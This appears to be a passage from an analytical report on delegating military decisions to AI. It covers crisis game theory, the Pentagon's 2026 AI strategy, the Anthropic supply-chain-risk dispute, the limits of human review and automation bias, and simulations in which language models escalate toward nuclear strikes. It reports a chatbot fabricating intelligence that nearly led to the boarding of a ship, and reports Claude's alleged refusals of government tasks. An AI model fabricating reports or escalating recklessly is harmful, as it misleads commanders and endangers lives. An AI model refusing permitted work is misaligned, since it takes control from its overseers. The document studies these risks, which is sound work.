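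If the rival keeps human review, a state gets 10 − 200*p* by delegating and 0 by holding back. If the rival delegates, the state gets −400*p* by delegating too and −10 − 200*p* by holding back. The advantage of delegating is 10 − 200*p* in both cases, so while *p* is below 5 per cent, delegating is the better choice whatever the rival does. Game theorists say that delegating then "dominates".

At a *p* of 3 per cent, each delegation costs each state 6 on average. The expected results, with state A's first, are:

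| | B keeps human review | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human review** | 0, 0 | −16, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, −16 | −12, −12 |

Both states delegate, and each ends up about 12 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A delegates because it weighs the 10 it gains against the 6 it expects to lose, and ignores the 16 that B loses as a result.

An informal promise wouldn't solve the problem, because a state that trusts its rival to hold back can still gain 4 by delegating. The two states would need a way to detect delegation and a penalty of more than 4 for it. In this game, the rival's choice affects how bad the outcome is, but delegating is the better choice either way, even though politicians usually justify it by pointing to the rival.

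Delegating dominates whenever *p* is smaller than the advantage of delegating alone divided by the loss from an accident, which here is 10/200, or 5 per cent. Suppose an imminent attack raises the advantage to 30. The threshold rises to 15 per cent, and a system with an 8 per cent risk, which both states had sensibly refused in peacetime, now looks acceptable. But an accident during a crisis is also more likely to start a war. If the loss rises from 200 to 1,000, the threshold falls to 3 per cent, and both states should be more careful than in peacetime. Much of the disagreement about crises is about whether leaders will focus on the advantage of delegating or the loss from an accident.

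The states may also be wrong about *p*. Suppose the advantage is 10 again and both states believe *p* is 3 per cent when it is 8. They delegate, expecting to lose 12 each, but lose 32 each on average. Neither would have delegated if both had known the true value of *p*.

If only A misjudges the risk, A delegates alone and gets 10 − 16, or −6. B, which did its testing properly and held back, gets −26, a loss more than four times as large as A's. Delegating as well would lower B's payoff to −32.

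Such errors are easy to make, because a system that fails rarely will usually look safe. A system with an 8 per cent risk of an accident in each crisis has a 19 per cent chance of getting through 20 independent trials without one. To be reasonably sure that the risk is below 5 per cent, testers would need about 59 trials without an accident, since a system with a 5 per cent risk would achieve that less than one time in 20. No state has 59 real crises to learn from, so states have to rely on exercises, and less realistic exercises provide weaker evidence.

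In this game, overestimating the risk never hurts the two states taken together, because delegation only moves an advantage from one to the other. In reality, faster coordination might benefit both, for example by preventing strikes on the wrong building, and then too much caution would do harm. Real states also face each other more than once, and if each can see what the other is doing, fear of retaliation may keep both from delegating.

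### The Pentagon's AI strategy

United States policy closely follows the argument for delegation. In the AI strategy the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race and tells senior commanders that "speed wins". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert for contractors, describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, which Hegseth followed with a speech on 12 January.

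Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He doesn't say whether "alignment" means that AI systems follow their makers' goals or that departments agree with each other. If he means AI systems, he has turned a claim about crises into a standing policy. He also tells officials to approach risk "as if we were at war", which puts the pressure of a crisis on decisions they could make slowly.

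Several of his orders leave less time to find out how likely an accident is. He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He lists testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring, as areas where officials must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Project leaders must report how fast they are deploying their systems, and the department ranks a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact.

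Hegseth asks the department to measure the "mission impact" of AI as well as its rate of adoption. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* therefore overstates the case when it objects that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. But Hegseth doesn't ask for error rates, and a system's mistakes can also have a large impact on a mission.

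The strategy would also make delegation harder to reverse. Hegseth tells the services to put aside "legacy approaches to combat" and to redesign their work as if AI had existed from the start. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI will go to the Pentagon's cost assessment office, which may adjust their funding. A commander who runs an exercise to check that her staff can still plan an airlift by hand might therefore risk its funding.

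Hegseth does require contractors to build systems from parts that the department can replace, which should make it easier to drop a bad model. But replacing one model with another doesn't return any authority to people. He doesn't order anyone to remove humans from decisions about force, but the strategy rewards officials for delegating quickly and leaves them to decide how far to go.

### The dispute with Anthropic

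The strategy also required AI service contracts to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic, whose Claude model the Pentagon had used in military operations since 2024, wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. The government cited national security in rejecting any restriction, as Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon says it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who may set limits.

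On 3 March 2026 Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes a court order that attributes the decision to the company's refusal. The government used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

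The Pentagon argues that a commander can't rely on a model whose maker may decide what it will do. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this argument on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. He wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerns a supplier's conduct, not its motives.

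By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's account, explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited times when Claude had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved these issues.

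Anthropic says that its limits reflect concerns about privacy and AI safety, that it stated them openly, and that the government punished it for speaking out. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California agreed with the company about the designation under the other law. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and gave no basis for believing that it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, argued that the law doesn't cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

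On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

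The Pentagon has a point that a commander has less effective control than she thinks if a supplier can change how the model she depends on behaves. But the department's remedy transfers that control from the company to itself without showing that a commander could stop the model in time. Anthropic's two exceptions wouldn't have dealt with this either, because they covered weapons and surveillance. They left the government free to use Claude for planning and ranking targets, where much of the delegation in military coordination takes place.

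The dispute may also affect what other suppliers are willing to refuse. Mishra and colleagues note that Google, Meta and OpenAI had all dropped earlier bans on military use of their models. AI companies face something like the two-player game, because a company that insists on limits can lose its contracts to one that doesn't. Some of their employees disagree, and a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

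The case is mixed evidence on whether armed forces can stop using an AI model they have adopted. The Pentagon began removing Claude in the middle of a war, so a determined government can withdraw a model. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which the company complained contradicted the ban. Even if officials believed Claude was a danger to national security, they apparently thought switching it off at once would be worse.

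### Giving up control on purpose

In all of this, commanders accept a loss of control to gain speed. A state might also give up control to show its rival that it can't stop.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in the 1960s. A threat to start a nuclear war against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. But a leader can raise the risk of war without deciding to start one, which Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountaineers tied together. One can't credibly threaten to jump, but if he moves closer to the edge, a slip becomes more likely and the other may give in.

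In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader could make a similar commitment by delegating to software that will fire when a condition is met, without a further human decision. The commitment works only if the leader can't undo it in the time available, which means the leader has lost control.

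Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They first read a version with an ambiguous warning, then one in which Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so. Some read that Putin himself would decide whether to launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically.

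| Experiment | Participants | Automated threat compared with a threat that Putin would carry out himself |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | Russian nuclear use seemed 12.3 percentage points more likely; 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9 per cent |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public, with milder wording | More believable; no statistically significant effect on willingness to cross the line |
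| October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions | No more believable (39.1 against 38.5 per cent); support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |

The first experiment told participants outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. When Schwartz and Horowitz used milder wording without that sentence, part of the effect became too uncertain to rely on.

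Oddly, members of Parliament were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they thought it was no more likely to end in nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The nine-point difference among 117 politicians amounts to only about ten people, so the finding needs a larger sample before anyone bases a theory on it.

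Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect. In the first experiment, 56 per cent of participants thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after an explicit threat, compared with 35 per cent after an ambiguous one. A leader can therefore gain much of the benefit by threatening explicitly, without automating anything.

An explicit threat also has drawbacks. It made the public more hostile to Russia and more willing to spend money on defence. They also rated accidental nuclear use over 13 points more likely when the threat was automated. This could discourage a leader from building an automated system, or encourage one who wants the other side to fear accidents.

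Participants in all three experiments also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. A real adversary would have trouble confirming such an order. In a game of chicken, the other driver can see a steering wheel thrown onto the road, but a government could announce that its launch software is running and secretly keep an override. If its rival suspects a bluff, the state has taken on the risk of an accident and gained very little. If both states make the commitment and neither learns of the other's in time, neither can back down to avoid war.

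Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automated threats. They suggest that their findings may also apply to conventional forces, but nobody has yet tested whether a headquarters could frighten a rival by announcing that its troop movements were automatic.

### Why commanders might hold back

Leaders generally dislike limiting their own options. The Texas National Security Review article raises this objection to predictions of automated nuclear war, and good evidence supports it. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions about nuclear weapons. Britain, France and China have also made commitments on nuclear command. In 2016 the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers said he liked having a "man in the loop" on the B-21, and the Air Force chose not to develop it as an uncrewed nuclear aircraft.

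These promises cover the decisions that leaders guard most closely. A general who would never let software launch a missile may let it reroute tankers, because that doesn't feel like giving up command. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that every nuclear state would keep such a promise, and think that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The article reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. A state confident that it could retaliate after a first strike has little reason to take dangerous risks with AI, while a state that fears for its arsenal has more reason to.

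Commanders also have a selfish reason to avoid bad software, because unreliable systems lose battles. Modern armed forces test their equipment strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI has been a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. This is a good reason to doubt that armies will deploy a system just because it is fast. If a system sends fuel to the wrong place every week, its users will complain and someone will fix it or throw it out. The argument is less convincing for a system that works well for years and then fails badly in a situation that nobody tested, because its good record persuades people to trust it. The argument also assumes that the tests take place, and Hegseth has told officials to treat some of them as obstacles.

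Many crises leave plenty of time to think. During the war in Ukraine, American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russian lines in the south collapsed. The Biden administration set up task forces and ran simulations to plan its response. Officials with that much time don't need to hand a decision to software for the sake of speed. The premise that leaders fear delay above all is therefore false for many decisions by presidents and ministers, even in dangerous crises.

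A crisis that lasts for weeks can still include a few minutes in which an officer has to judge a radar track. Planners usually decide in advance who will make that judgement, and they may give it to a machine if they expect a person to have too little time. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had very little time, but he correctly decided that it was a false alarm and reported a malfunction. If his superiors had automated the judgement to save time, they would have left it to the system that had raised the false alarm.

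## When human approval stops being control

Armed forces usually respond to concerns about delegating decisions to AI by promising that a person will make every final decision. The Pentagon says this about Agent Network, and nuclear powers have made similar commitments about their weapons. Futurism's *Moral Hazard* quotes analysts who agree that commanders are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently, but who warn that in practice commanders may become too willing to defer to the software.

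An officer's approval controls an operation only if she would notice a bad recommendation and reject it, as Stanislav Petrov did with a false missile warning in 1983. If she would approve anything, her review has no effect on which strikes take place.

To refuse a bad recommendation, an officer needs enough time to examine it, evidence that doesn't come from the system she is checking, and the competence to judge that evidence. She also needs the freedom to refuse, which means that saying no stops the action and doesn't end her career. Having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, if she has a whole afternoon but nothing to read except the AI's own summary, she can check only whether the summary contradicts itself.

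### How a crisis removes the conditions

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) begins with a fictional scene in which all four conditions fail within a minute or so. Lieutenant Colonel Rostova is on duty at an American command post in Europe when an AI system reports a swarm of attack drones over the Baltics and recommends firing at it. The screen shows 98.7 per cent confidence. Rostova tries to call a ground unit that could look at the sky, but someone is jamming the whole sector. A newly arrived officer remarks that the system was almost always right in training. Another message warns that each minute of delay raises the risk to NATO forces by 42 per cent. A 60-second countdown starts, and the scene ends before she decides.

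The pressures in the story are realistic, though a story can't show how often events would unfold this way. A crisis brings in more reports and leaves less time for each. An enemy has good reason to jam the links reviewers would use to check reports, or to feed false data into them. The most experienced officers can't work every shift, and the situation may be new to all of them.

Rostova keeps her formal right to refuse throughout, but a wrong refusal would expose her to more blame than a wrong approval. If she refuses and the drones are real, soldiers may die, and investigators will find a record of her overriding a 98.7 per cent warning. If she approves and the drones turn out to be harmless, she can cite the same record in her defence. An officer who cares about her career therefore has a reason to approve even when she has doubts.

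### The arithmetic of review

Of the four conditions, time is the easiest to calculate. A headquarters with ten reviewers on duty around the clock, which would take at least 30 people working in shifts, would have 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of review time a day. If an AI system produced 1,000 recommendations a day, the reviewers could spend 14.4 minutes on each. If it produced 1,000 an hour, they would have 600 minutes for the same number, or 36 seconds each.

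American forces struck targets at close to the slower rate on the first day of the Iran war, and the faster rate is Vice Admiral Whitworth's figure for Maven. At Whitworth's rate, a headquarters would need 240 reviewers on duty at once to keep 14.4 minutes of review for each target.

Some errors will get past any reviewer. If 2 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 20 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of those stop 14 and approve 6. In general, the number of errors that pass is

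*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. The values of *e* and *c* here are invented, but they show how much depends on the pace.

| Recommendations | Time for each | Share of errors caught | Errors approved in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 14.4 minutes | 70 per cent | 6 |
| 1,000 an hour | 36 seconds | 70 per cent | 144 |
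| 1,000 an hour | 36 seconds | 30 per cent | 336 |

The middle row assumes that people are as careful in 36 seconds as in 14 minutes, which is unlikely.

A more accurate AI system might not reduce the number of errors that reviewers approve. If engineers halve the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong instead of 20. But reviewers who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully. If they catch 40 per cent of the errors instead of 70, they still approve 6.

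Adding a second reviewer helps if she has her own evidence. She would catch 70 per cent of the 6 errors the first reviewer missed, leaving about 2. But if both read the same summary, whatever misled the first will probably mislead the second.

A sensible staff would also give some recommendations more time than others. In an hour, ten reviewers could spend 10 seconds on each of 900 routine recommendations and still have four and a half minutes for each of the other 100. Many recommendations need no review, because no air force could strike 1,000 targets an hour. But someone has to pick the 100 that deserve attention. If the AI system that made the recommendations also sorts them, a mistaken recommendation that it rates as routine will get only 10 seconds of review.

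### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

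The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the report looked like any other, and commanders acted on it as though it were accurate. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board.

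Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued on its voyage.

CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources. All four said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two described preparations to board it, and two said aircraft were airborne, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. CNN couldn't find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The outline of the story is credible because four people support it. Only one of them claimed that the report "almost started a war", and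 China might have responded to a boarding with no more than a furious protest.

The missing condition for control was independent information. The commanders had a document that appeared to contain an analyst's judgement of the evidence, but it repeated a chatbot's answer. Ten more commanders reading the same document would have been no better able to reject it. The chatbot had also used real classified material, which would have made its answer harder to dismiss.

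The analyst's competence is harder to assess. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* cites several of CNN's sources who said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. Some officials also said the technology was putting analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. An analyst with a queue of requests may know that chatbots make mistakes and still not have an hour to reread a manifest.

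The operation did not go ahead because officials had time to recheck the underlying intelligence. Intercepting a ship takes a while to arrange, so they could do this while the preparations continued. They were also free to refuse, even with aircraft in the air. If the same chatbot had misidentified a missile launcher that was about to fire, they might have had no time to check.

Among the four levels of failure, this was only a wrong recommendation, which people rejected in time. How reassuring that is depends on why they checked. If a routine check caught the error, the approval process worked, though very late, but if one officer just happened to be curious, the military was lucky. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information about which checks, if any, the report passed before it reached the people preparing the operation.

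Similar errors had happened before, according to CNN's sources. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. This is more worrying given how widely the military uses AI. The Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its portal for AI models, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in a million led to a false report like this one, ten million prompts would produce ten of them.

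### Experiments on automation bias

The analyst and the commanders may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Psychologists first studied it in places like cockpits, and a few researchers have since tested for it in military tasks.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile on their own. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and they could change their answer. Comparing the two answers showed who gave up their own judgement, and whether they did so for a human or an AI.

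The people who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and a description of the adviser as highly competent also affected their answers. The effect of the description suggests that a general who praises a system to her staff could make them worse at checking it.

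The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the experiment can't predict how often a trained officer would defer. The curve is its most useful result for armed forces, because a short introductory course might take people from mild distrust to too much trust. The Pentagon has recently given AI tools to a very large number of beginners.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton business school tested how far people follow an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong. They gave nearly 1,400 participants reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether the assistant's answers were correct. In the first of three experiments, when the assistant was right, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than when people worked alone; when it was wrong, their accuracy was 15 points lower. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive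 surrender". Defense One (2026) reports a related finding that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results.

Deferring to the assistant wasn't foolish, because accuracy rose 25 points when it was right and fell 15 when it was wrong. An assistant that was right more than about 38 per cent of the time would therefore have raised average accuracy. Staff officers who trust a good system may likewise make fewer mistakes overall. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and boarding a Chinese ship by mistake matters far more than misjudging a fuel delivery.

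Experience might protect people less than expected. Defense One also quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive methods they need to spot rare exceptions, and a crisis may well consist of these.

A chatbot that agrees with its user can also leave him with less independent information. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour had much the same effect as giving people evidence that confirmed their views. It made them more confident and "no closer to the truth". *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026) raises a similar worry about heads of government. A president who suspects that a rival is about to attack could ask an AI adviser, get back his own suspicion presented as objective analysis,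 and mistake it for a second source.

### Staff wargames with AI advisers

Wilcox and Metcalf saw something like automation bias among military staff at the US Army War College. On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre-level staffs played a wargame set in the Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. At first, the organisers discouraged the team from using AI because of what they had seen in earlier games. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a solution.

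Donovan's plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. Thirty minutes into play, the team realised the plan couldn't work. Even then, one member defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the plan had anchored the team, meaning that the players kept reasoning from it after they had reason to drop it. The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

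The players were competent enough to find the flaw, and they did. They were also free to reject the plan. But they lost half an hour on a plan they might have avoided by first working out for themselves what forces they had.

In another exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they didn't just copy it. But none of them mentioned Taiwan, and the AI didn't prompt them to. Wilcox and Metcalf blame this on the design of such models, which they say can't reason about situations without precedent. That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the students missed it too, though they presumably could reason about unprecedented situations. A safer conclusion is that an AI adviser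 may share its users' blind spot, in which case consulting it gives them no independent check.

An earlier exercise was more encouraging. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI version of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions, with a human one in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. On every turn, the AI council covered nearly every angle a policymaker might consider. It proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human council had considered. The humans concentrated on the few issues they thought most urgent and made large decisions about those.

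An adviser like this could make a reviewer better informed, but it also gives her more to read. In a crisis, if it lists everything, she has to work out which two items matter before the next turn. Neither institution's exercises were controlled experiments with many teams, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal, so the exercises are better evidence of how staff and software can go wrong together than of how often they do.

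### Patriot batteries and target checks in Gaza

Soldiers have died because crews approved a machine's mistake. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can fire either automatically or only when its crew approves. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men aboard, Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own.

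A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full independent picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms. They could have held their fire, but they would have risked being hit if the system had correctly identified a missile heading towards them.

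On 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later concluded that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the board counted roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, software that mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would raise four false alarms for every real missile. An operator who knew only that the software was 99.9 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft would have greatly overestimated the chance that an alarm was real.

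The Patriot's software was far simpler than today's AI, but its crew was in much the same position as people who review AI recommendations today. More recent reports from Gaza describe people approving targets even faster, though no missile appeared to be heading towards them.

In April 2024 the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, before authorising a strike. One officer described his contribution as a "stamp of approval". The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

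The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is. They conflict less than they seem to over the checks, because an army can require independent examinations and its officers can still spend only 20 seconds on each one. Outsiders can't verify how long the reviews took. If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, and checking that a target was male would not have cleared any of the men wrongly marked.

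### Whether people do better without AI

Defenders of military AI can rightly reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. In 1993, American officials came close to the mistake of 2026 without using a chatbot. They believed that a Chinese ship, the *Yin He*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. ADST's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018), an oral history from an association that interviews retired diplomats, includes a recollection that Tony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, was planning to stop the ship on the high seas. Someone wondered whether the Chinese were setting the Americans up. Inspectors eventually searched the ship in a Saudi port and didn't find the chemicals.

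People can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. If the crew had trusted the system more, the passengers might have survived.

The Minab school strike shows how a human warning can get lost. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed what part AI played in it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. The United States had classified the building as a naval facility, but it had since become a school. The analyst recorded the changes in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so a reviewer who relied on that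 database could have missed the warning no matter how long they spent on the target. Air Force Times reports that a central question in the inquiries, whether a human had verified the target, was still unanswered.

These cases show that the right comparison is with real people, not perfect ones. They don't show that adding AI reduces harm, because AI changes the number of decisions as well as the error rate. Suppose a staff working by hand approves 40 targets a day and gets 5 per cent wrong, which is 2 errors. With AI, the same staff reviews 1,000 recommendations a day and approves 6 errors, as in the earlier calculation. Its error rate falls to about 0.6 per cent, but it makes three times as many mistakes. AI has prevented many wrongful deaths if the force would have struck all those targets anyway, but has caused more if the force strikes them only because the software can find them.

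AI errors may also be less independent than human ones. If two headquarters use the same model, both copies may misread a manifest in the same way, and the commanders would then take the agreement as confirmation. Two human analysts will often misread it in different ways, and their disagreement gives the commanders a reason to look again.

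## How language models decide in simulated crises

An officer who checks an AI's recommendations will seldom have to stop a disaster if the model tends towards caution. But if the model grows more aggressive as time runs out, she will get its worst advice when she has the least time to check it. Researchers can't watch language models advise governments in real nuclear crises, so they give the models invented crises and record what they choose.

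### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight imaginary nations dealt with each other for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one language model played all eight nations. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each day a nation could take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyber-attack, and others with no conflict.

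All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. The simulated nations tended to arm themselves in response to one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. The simulation had no human players, so it can't show whether human leaders would have escalated less.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added a comparison with human players in *Human vs. Machine*. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams to advise an American president. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team chose from 21 actions over two moves. Between the moves, a new AI-enabled weapon misfires and kills some of the Chinese crews. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams playing the same game, 80 times in each set-up.

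GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. Whether the models were more aggressive than the experts depended on the action. They were more likely to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

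The president's orders were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order of priority. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with these orders than without them, despite the instruction to avoid escalation. Perhaps it gave most weight to the first priority, since firing early might protect sailors.

The simulated advisers also hardly disagreed with each other. Lamparth and colleagues describe the advisers' discussions as having a "farcical harmony". Even making the players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths had no significant effect. These models would therefore probably have done a poor job of simulating a sceptical general for a headquarters.

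### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London designed a longer game with newer models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other. State Alpha has more nuclear warheads, and State Beta has a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

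The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder, a list of steps from the mildest to the most extreme. The American strategist Herman Kahn described a ladder with 44 rungs in 1965. Payne's has 30. He gave each rung a number for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions.

| Value | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions | From complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
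| 0 | Return to start line | Forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| 80 | Major conventional operations | A full-scale assault without nuclear weapons |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Nuclear posturing | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
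| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Several tactical strikes and a threat of worse |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning | Prepare the strike on the cities |
| 1,000 | Strategic nuclear war | Attack the enemy's capital and population |

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, then forecast what its opponent would do. It sent a public signal and chose a private action, and the two didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

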